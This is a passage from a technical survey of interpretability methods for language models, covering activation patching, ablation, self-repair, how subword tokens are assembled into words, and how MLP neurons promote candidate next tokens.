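In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use both the logit lens and patching on the same state. The logit lens at "Tower" after layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", rather than to the lens's top token.

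A common metric is the logit difference $D$, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the patch closes:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}}-D_{\text{target}}}$$

If $D$ is −1 for the Colosseum prompt, 3 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and 2 after the patch, the recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%. A recovery of zero means the patch left $D$ unchanged. Recovery can also be negative or above 100%.

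Some high values are trivial. For example, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives 100%, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else.

### Patching in and patching out

The experiment above patches information about the Eiffel Tower into a run that lacks it. A researcher can also patch that information out, by copying a state from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching out tests whether the behaviour needs the state that was replaced.

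Patching in and patching out can give different results. In the paper's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Patching out either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. But if the target prompt consists of random words, patching in the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, while patching in the neuron's output restores "Prize". If two components can each produce the prediction alone, patching in either one restores it, but patching out only one has no effect.

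The neuron's output is sufficient because it includes the result of the earlier steps. Likewise, a successful patch at layer 20 may show only that the answer is present by that layer, with most of the computation done in earlier layers.

### Removing a component or a layer

Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a neutral value. The main variants, together with layer deletion and early exit, answer different questions about a prediction:

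| Method | Change to the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set a component's output to zero | Does the prediction survive if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Use the component's average output over many texts | Does the prediction depend on how this output varies between texts? |
| Resample ablation | Use the component's output from another text | Does the prediction depend on this output matching this text? |
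| Layer deletion | Pass the state on as if the layer added nothing | Can the other layers reach the prediction without this one? |
| Early exit | Skip every layer after a given depth | Is the prediction already available at that depth? |

Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, since nothing in training makes it neutral. Later layers may also rely on a part of the component's output that is the same for every text, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so disruptive that its reduced models had to keep more components to perform well. Resample ablation uses values that occur in practice, but they carry information about the wrong text, so predictions may get worse because of misleading information as well as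 missing information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

An early exit that uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding is the same calculation as the logit lens, so neither result is independent evidence for the other. A correct early prediction shows that the remaining layers are unnecessary for that token, but an incorrect one may only mean that the state stores the answer in a form the unembedding can't decode.

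The results of deleting a layer can differ from both. In the worked example of a four-layer model, the lens's top token changes from A to B at layer 3, which adds (0, 2) to the state. If a researcher deletes layer 3 and layer 4 still adds (−2, 0), the final state is (0, 1) instead of (0, 3), and the model still predicts B, with a probability of 0.67. Deleting only layer 4 also leaves B on top, with a probability of 0.73. The model predicts A only if the researcher deletes both layers.

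### Unnatural states

Patching can create states that never occur in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states of two numbers that fill a disc. If the disc is centred on (0, 0) and has a radius of 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Replacing the second number of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if the new state activates a route that ordinary text never uses, the patch may produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

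Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how to detect such cases. They gave four language models hidden routes that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew exactly which patches relied on a hidden route. The distance between a patched state and natural states was a poor predictor of this, and on a pronoun task it did worse than chance. It worked better to hold the later neurons within their usual ranges and check whether the patch still produced the answer.

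In the unmodified models, this test found no successful whole-state patch that relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. But it detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, compared with 80–94% of those in which single neurons left their ranges. Searching for a direction to patch was riskier than copying a whole state. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions.

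A useful control is to make an equally large change somewhere else. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patches at two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3 moved the states about equally far from their original values but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, a difference that general disruption would not explain.

### How the metric and the prompts change the result

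Patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate the components that represent the person, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

The result also depends on how the target prompt is made. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject's name with adding random noise to its embedding. When they patched five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while swapped names gave one that was hardly noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that the model recalls facts in early-to-middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda suspect that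 noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping names.

A logit that rises steadily over ten layers can look like a sudden jump when a researcher plots the token's probability or rank instead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point. Rank changes only when one token overtakes another.

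They prefer the logit difference, but it has a weakness too. A patch that only disrupts the run may bring the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" close together. If they became equal in the example above, $D$ would move from −1 to 0, and the formula would give 25% recovery even though the patch added no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

### Self-repair

The remaining layers may also compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the direct contribution.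 Without compensation, it should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers used the output.

When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributed 2 logits would lower the top token's logit by only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had earlier found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused them. Chinchilla 7B compensated in this way despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

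Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the state vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

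Some of the compensation may be part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2, a layer often partly cancels what the previous layer added. Strengthening the previous layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it made the next layer oppose it less. Removing a layer can therefore also remove the need for a correction.

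A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because later components can compensate for its removal. But Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this compensation is usually partial, so ablating an important component should still have a visible effect. A large gap between the ablation effect and the component's direct contribution to the output suggests compensation.

### Whether one layer retrieves a fact

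In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used patching to test which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they chose 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should give "German".

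They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They copied the state at the name's positions after a given layer into the same positions in all higher layers. If the model still answered "German", further processing of the name was unnecessary.

They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer but no longer is if any layer is removed. The search started from the name's embedding and skipped as many layers as possible at each step. For example, the embedding might go straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The skipped layers received states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so they could not supply "German". A second search allowed paths to end at any depth.

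| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer needed at the name | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Cases with a different path in the second search | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer in the second search | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average path length in the second search | 9.5 | 10.5 |

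In about a third of prompts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

The state at the end of a path was necessary but often not sufficient. Replacing it and the states above it with those for Bill Gates broke the prediction in over 99% of cases on the first paths. But when the researchers kept only that final state, copied it into the higher layers and used the Bill Gates states below it, the prediction failed in 44.5% of cases for Llama and 56% for Qwen. In those cases, the later tokens must also have depended on information from earlier states of the name.

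The evidence that recall takes several layers is strong. The claim that recall skips layers fits Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the first paths used every layer up to their end. The alternative paths show what the models can do under patching, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary runs use them. Where these paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of an earlier state of Merkel's name instead of the Bill Gates states, the alternative paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three in Qwen.

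The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that models store facts across many layers. Under the paper's definition, a layer on a path might retrieve part of the fact, or it might only convert the name into a form that another layer can use. Either kind of layer would be necessary, but only one that retrieves part of the fact would store anything about Merkel's language.

A claim that a model predicts "German" at layer 5 could therefore mean that layer 5 is the last layer that needs to process Merkel's name, the first layer after which a lens shows "German", or the layer whose removal breaks the prediction. These can be different layers, and the first two can concern different token positions, since the model predicts "German" at the last token, not at the name. If the model has a backup path, removing any one layer may not break the prediction.

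## How the model assembles the word it has just read

A researcher can split "poor" into "␣po" and "or", and "error" into "␣err" and "or". The model might predict "␣people" after "poor" and "␣message" after "error", but it has to make both predictions at the token "or". The embedding of "or" is the same in both words, so it doesn't identify the word. To predict well, the model has to bring information about the first piece to the position of the last one and work out which word they form.

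Assembling a word from its tokens is called detokenization, and some researchers treat it as the first of several stages of processing. It is separate from predicting the next token, so a state can represent "error" without ranking "error" highly as a prediction. Because a logit lens can therefore miss a word that the model has assembled, researchers usually compare the state with a representation of the whole word.

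### Decoding a word from its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the state at a word's last token contains the identity of the whole word. They ran Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text and saved, after every layer, the state at the last token of each multi-token word. In a new prompt, they asked the model to repeat a word twice, with a single saved state in place of the word. If the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word, the state must have contained the word's identity.

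The model could usually repeat the word from a state that had passed through three to five layers, though some words took up to 15. For 23% of multi-token words, it couldn't repeat the word from any layer's state. Those states may still hold the word in a form that the model can't read as input. Even when the model succeeded, the word may have been only partly assembled, because the second run sends the vector through all the layers again. The measured depth also depends on how the state is read. When the researchers artificially split single-token words and compared the states with the input embeddings, the match was best at layer 15.

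Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps. In the first two or three layers, the word's last token attends strongly to the earlier pieces, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. MLPs then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When the researchers removed those MLP outputs, in about 5% of the layers, the share of artificially split words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the MLPs store an "inner lexicon" from which the model retrieves words.

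### Why early layers look at nearby tokens

If early layers assemble words, they should depend mostly on the last few tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in a series of posts on how models recall facts. The team ran a model on long passages, ran it again on only the last five tokens of each, and compared the states at the final position. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. (The team first subtracted the average state, which all tokens share.)

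The states were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity declined gradually until about layer 10. But it was below 1 even in the first layers, so these layers also use some distant context. When the model was given only the final token, the similarity was much lower, even after the first layer. The early states therefore contain more than the token's own embedding.

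Tokens made of letters, apart from very common words such as "of", depended least on distant context. Punctuation depended on it much more. The team guesses that many of the letter tokens are word fragments, which the model has to assemble before it can do much else with them.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, explain part of this preference from the weights of GPT-2 Small, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, each starting state is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a learned position vector $p$. In the first layer, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

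$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights of the head, and normalisation divides each state by $\sigma$. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term with $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ compares the two tokens regardless of where they are, while the terms with $p_iWp_j^{\top}$ and $bp_j^{\top}$ depend almost entirely on position.

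The researchers fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated the token term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In two of the twelve heads, "␣sap" ranked first, which completes "sapiens". In one of these, head 7, "Al" ranked second, which completes "Aliens". Head 7 also gives high scores to "Tok" before "yo" and "␣Michael" before "␣Jackson", so it links the parts of names as well as the parts of words. The position terms add a general preference for nearby tokens. Together, the terms direct attention to tokens that are close to the current one and likely to belong with it.

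The model must attend to "␣sap" to assemble "sapiens", but that attention alone doesn't assemble the word. Kamoda and colleagues also note that when a token is already a whole word, the model has nothing to assemble, and they haven't found what stops it from attending to nearby tokens in that case.

### Comparing a split word with the whole

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially. Every split word then had a reference, namely the state that the model computes for the same word as a single token. The paper's measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two states near the end of the network:

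$$c=\cos\left(h^{30}_{\text{last piece}},\;h^{30}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

The paper numbers the model's 32 layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer and layer 30 is the second to last. The researchers avoided the final layer because it reshapes the state for next-token prediction.

The model is more likely to make the same prediction after a split word as after the whole word when the split has high canonicity. The most probable next token was the same 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

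The model can assemble "advanced" from one split but fails with another. After "␣ad" + "vanced", its predictions are almost the same as after the whole word, with a KL divergence of 0.05, and include "technology" and the beginning of "manufacturing". After "␣advance" + "d", which a person would find more natural, the predictions include "raft" and "iet", which make sense only if the model treats "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

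Two more words show the same pattern:

| Input | Canonicity | KL divergence from whole word | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣shown | | | in, on, below |
| ␣sh + own | 0.96 | 0.06 | in, on, below |
| ␣show + n | 0.29 | 4.51 | ights, roll, eth |
| ␣median | | | household, income, sal |
| ␣med + ian | 0.92 | 0.31 | et, income, of |
| ␣media + n | 0.26 | 5.85 | ation, in, ama |

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference, because the tokenizer would not normally produce either split of these words. A likelier reason is that "vanced" almost identifies "advanced" by itself, while "d" and "n" occur in many words. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since "␣g" + "ender" has a canonicity of 0.98 and "␣ge" + "nder" only 0.36.

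### What attention and the MLP contribute

To find out where assembly succeeds or fails, Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of split words. Each pair had one split with high canonicity and one with low canonicity, and the two shared either their first or their last token. They copied one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how far the final state moved towards the successful run's word, as a share of the gap between the two original runs.

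| Example pair | Differing token | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣po + or, ␣err + or | first | 53% | at most 28%, in layer 2 |
| ␣fo + lder, ␣fo + od | last | 1% | 53%, in layer 1 |

When the first token differs, the last position starts out the same in both runs. The MLP can't distinguish "poor" from "error" until attention has brought over information about "␣po" or "␣err". Copying the attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run supplies that information, and the rest of the network can then build much of "poor" where it would otherwise have built "error".

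When the first token is shared, attention brings over nearly the same information in both runs. The two attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so copying one over the other changed almost nothing. The 1% means that attention's output doesn't explain why "folder" succeeds and "food" fails. The difference lies in how the MLP combines the information about "␣fo" with the last piece. Attention may still be necessary for "folder", since patching can only detect components that differ between the runs.

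Copying the output of the layer 0 MLP produced no comparable reconstruction, even though that MLP also processes "lder". This suggests that information about "lder" alone does not explain the effect of copying the layer 1 MLP's output. The layer 1 MLP is the first after the attention step that matters most, which fits the view that it combines the pieces.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. When the first token differed, copying the attention output raised agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. Copying the output from an unrelated word produced 3.9% agreement. The effect was largely specific to split words. For ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

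Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three closed 39%, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. Almost all of the effect came from what the heads copy from the first token, and very little from their attention patterns. Their output points only weakly towards the embedding of the whole word, with a cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention therefore gives the last position a small signal about "␣po" that the MLP can use, rather than a finished "poor".

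However, attention heads may not be the natural unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined smaller components of a model's weights and found that one pair, in layer 1, directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two components destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP does not look words up in a lexicon. When they scaled the layer 1 MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they say rules out discrete retrieval. The argument seems weak, because scaling the output changes how much of a vector enters the residual stream, not how the MLP produced it. Gradually adding more of a stored vector could also raise canonicity smoothly.

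### Words in more than two pieces

Only the first piece distinguishes "participation" ("␣part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion") from "anticipation" ("␣ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion"), and it is three positions before the last. To measure how many layers the model needs to assemble such words, the researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, by layer 5 for three-piece words, and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

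The depth grows slowly because the middle pieces pass information along. Replacing the state at one middle piece with the state from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece, even though the middle token was the same in both runs. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and each successive piece mattered about one layer later. Replacing the states at all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so the remaining pieces can partly compensate when only one is replaced.

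### Positional encoding and depth

The same division between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The depth varied greatly with how each model represents token positions. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their score reflects the distance between the tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to the distance. Learned absolute encoding, as in GPT-2, adds a trained vector for each position to the embedding.

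| Positional encoding | Models | Layer that reaches 80%, two pieces | Layer that reaches 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Model size, number of layers, training data and tokenizer don't explain the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, for example, share their training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J reached 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. Still, no two of the twelve models differ only in positional encoding, so the evidence is only correlational.

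The researchers suggest that models with learned positions must first identify which token is the previous one, but they haven't tested this. The weights of GPT-2 Small complicate the explanation because its first layer already favours nearby tokens, though perhaps that preference is too imprecise to single out the previous one.

In GPT-2 XL, a word in four pieces reaches the 80% mark only at layer 17 of 48, so a lens applied at an earlier layer may show predictions from a state in which the model has not yet identified the word.

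Model families may also combine the pieces in different ways. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran two pieces of a word through a model separately, added their states, and checked whether a fitted rotation could align the sum with the whole word's state. This worked well in Gemma 2, even in later layers. In Llama 3 it worked only moderately, and only at the embedding layer, unless the model had processed both pieces in the same input. Llama 3 therefore seems to depend on an interaction between the pieces that addition can't replace.

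### Predicting whether assembly will succeed

If early layers determine the outcome, it should be predictable from their states. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 states of the splits with the highest canonicity and subtracted the average for those with the lowest. They scored new states by how far they point along the resulting direction. In Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time for words in isolation. The figure was 97% with a direction fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences, and 91% when the direction from isolated words was applied to new words in sentences.

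These figures are high, but the test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, where success is hardest to predict. The probe might also be partly detecting the last piece itself, since splits that end in "d" or "n" may usually fail. The probe shows that the outcome can be read at layer 2, but it doesn't show that later layers use this direction.

### From artificial splits to ordinary text

The canonicity measure works only for words that also exist as a single token, so it excludes the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers split in practice. Assembly probably matters most for those words. Low canonicity shows only that the split word's state differs from the whole word's, and the model might still represent the word in another usable form.

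In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models text split in ways the tokenizer would never produce. Qwen 2.5 7B, after training to follow instructions, kept 93% of its usual performance on average. But when text was split into single characters, models without such training responded with nonsense such as "haviin". The researchers attribute this to models treating odd splits as misspellings, which models without instruction training then imitate. When a model fails on an artificially split word, the failure may therefore partly reflect its response to an apparent misspelling.

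Models appear to need the assembled words when the input is this unusual. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed questions to three models one character at a time. Removing the direction for each original token from the states of its characters reduced accuracy greatly when the removal began in early layers, but hardly at all when it began in late ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the original tokens were recoverable in early layers, but removing those caused most of the loss in accuracy. Blocking attention in the first five layers between characters of the same token made the original tokens harder to recover.

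For words that tokenizers really do split, the best evidence beyond English comes from Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*. They applied a decoding method like that of Kaplan and colleagues to fourteen languages and found that models often assemble a word from its first token onward. In "L" + "ay" + "la", they could decode "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth. This fits the relays in artificially split words, but decoding alone can't show whether the same attention and MLP steps are responsible. Models also have to do far more assembly in some languages than in English. Qwen3, the main model in the study, has a tokenizer that splits a text in Odia, a language of eastern India, into almost ten times as many tokens as the same text in English.

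## How candidate next tokens first appear

At the last token of "error", a state can represent the whole word before "␣message" has a high score as the next token. Activation of a candidate here means a rise in its score or rank relative to other tokens. Suppose a layer changes the lens's logit for token $v$ by $\Delta u_v$, and $p$ is the lens's distribution before that layer. Then

$$\Delta\log p(v)=\Delta u_v-\log\sum_w p(w)\,e^{\Delta u_w}$$

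The last term is a kind of average of all the logit changes, weighted towards tokens that were already probable. A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than this average. In the worked example of a four-layer model, the average for layer 2 was about 1.14, so B became less probable although its logit rose by 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which the last layer of Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model, raises the logits of all tokens, which has no effect on their probabilities.

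The activation of a candidate token differs from the activation of a neuron, because a neuron can be highly active without helping the token that the model finally predicts, and attention can raise a token's score directly. It also differs from whether information can be decoded from a state. For example, a trained classifier might find "Norway" in a state that does not yet rank "krone" highly.

### How context and neurons raise a token

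Ferrando and colleagues trace how attention brings in context by splitting each attention block's contribution to a logit into one part for each position it reads from. The states at those positions already mix several input tokens, so the researchers also trace each part back to the input. In their illustration, the states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". If "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, the method attributes 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 of that increase to "upon". The method treats each state as a weighted mixture of input tokens, which is only an approximation once MLPs have processed the state.

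The MLP then responds to the combined information. Neuron $i$ adds its output vector $c_i$, multiplied by its activation $m_i$. If $e_v$ is the unembedding row of token $v$, and normalisation is left out, the neuron changes the token's logit by

$$\Delta u_v=m_i\,(e_v\cdot c_i)$$

The weights fix the dot product between a neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector, so the context determines only the size and sign of the neuron's activation. In an invented example, a neuron's vector has a dot product of 2 with "coffee", 1.8 with "tea" and −0.1 with "the". An activation of 1.5 adds 3 logits to "coffee" and 2.7 to "tea", and subtracts 0.15 from "the". One neuron can therefore raise a group of related tokens, and "coffee" can become the top candidate when several neurons raise groups that include it.

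### The evidence that MLPs promote tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced this view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They first tested whether the tokens whose scores a neuron raises have anything in common. They sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model whose tokens are whole words. Graduate students searched each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens for patterns shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another's included relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose".

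In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens for single neurons fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In WikiLM, the figures were 55% and 23%. The output of a whole MLP was much harder to interpret. Not counting patterns of common function words and punctuation, only 12% of its top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM fitted a pattern.

The researchers also tested whether a token reaches the top because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. They used 2,000 examples from Wikipedia and a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers, and examined two kinds of MLP update. In the first, the model's final prediction reached the top and stayed there through the last layer. In the second, the current top token lost its place. For each update, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions and recorded how much each changed the token's logit.

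| Model | What happened to the token | Highest change | Mean change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | reached the top | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | lost the top place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | reached the top | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | lost the top place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Tokens that reached the top usually had strong support from a few neurons. Tokens that lost the top place had a mean change near zero, so Geva and colleagues conclude that these tokens mostly fell behind because others rose. The first result is partly due to the test's design, which selected updates where the token gained ground. The second is more informative, but large increases and decreases can also average out to near zero, as the −3.6 in GPT-2 shows. The test also leaves out attention. The pattern did not hold in the last few layers, where some neurons strongly lowered the top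 token's score.

An intervention supports the claim that these vectors affect the output. The researchers chose ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This shows that the neurons can change the output when researchers force them on, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute in ordinary runs.

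### What later work corrected

Multiplying a neuron's vector by the unembedding captures only its direct effect on the logits. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) added the effects that pass through later layers in *Query Lens*. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Like a neuron, each feature has a fixed output vector and a variable activation. Before applying the unembedding, the researchers multiplied this vector by the combined derivative of all later layers:

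$$s=W_U\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J^{k}_{\text{MLP}})(I+J^{k}_{\text{Attn}})\Big]c_i$$

Keeping only the identity matrices gives the direct effect. The other terms describe how later attention blocks and MLPs respond to the feature.

To test both methods, Lee and colleagues forced features on after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. In four models, the direct method's top 25 tokens included 6–13% of these, and the corrected method's included 9–15%. Both results are far above chance in vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, and the correction helped more in early layers. But even the corrected method missed at least 85% of the tokens, so a sensible-looking list of top tokens is a poor guide to everything a feature promotes. The same is probably true for neurons.

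In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examines how much of a model's activity promotes the predicted token. He split the token's logit, measured relative to the average token, into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net result. At that ratio, a net result of 10 logits consists of 80 logits for the token and 70 against it.

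Oskin attributes most of this cancellation to routine maintenance of the residual stream. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, regardless of which token the model is about to predict. Few components seem to matter for any one token. In a 12-layer model he trained, keeping eight components and setting all the others at that position to zero typically left the predicted token unchanged. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. However, all components still ran normally at earlier positions, so the eight did not have to process the context there.

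He also found that a neuron's output weights alone narrow the tokens it drives only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, so researchers also need to know when the neuron is active and whether its activation is positive. In models with gated MLPs, which multiply two branches together, nearly half of the components that carried a prediction had negative activations. A neuron with a negative activation raises the tokens at the bottom of its list, which the students in the 2022 study did not examine.

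Geva and colleagues' central idea still stands after these corrections, since a few strong contributions do seem to raise a token to the top of the ranking. Their method of inferring a neuron's role from its highest-scoring tokens is less well supported.

### Early guesses at common tokens

If information from the context reaches a position gradually over the layers, the first candidates might be tokens that are likely in almost any text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied the released tuned lenses, which may be undertrained, to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used English Wikipedia passages cut off at random word boundaries, so the next token was usually punctuation or the start of a word.

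The researchers ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, these ten made up over 75% of the lens's top-ranked tokens after the first layer, but about 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first for about 10% of the passages in early layers and roughly four times as many by the final layer.

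Most of the early guesses differed from the final prediction. In the first layer, this was true of almost 80% of guesses among the ten most common tokens and close to 100% of guesses outside the hundred most common. The other models showed similar patterns. Gupta and colleagues call the whole process "Guess-then-Refine".

An early guess that remains the model's final prediction 20% of the time is better than always guessing "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text. The first layer's state must therefore contain some useful information about what comes next. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found similar agreement in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, using lenses trained on over three times as much text as the released ones. The final prediction was already the lens's top token at about 20% of positions after layer 1, and at 35% about a fifth of the way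 through the layers. The paper credits both attention and MLPs with introducing these candidates, in proportions that vary between model families. However, it compares only the sizes of their updates, which do not show which tokens' scores an update raises.

### Whether the lens favours common tokens

The result depends on the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite with the logit lens, where tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers. They reasonably distrust the logit lens in those layers, but the tuned lens could itself be biased towards common tokens.

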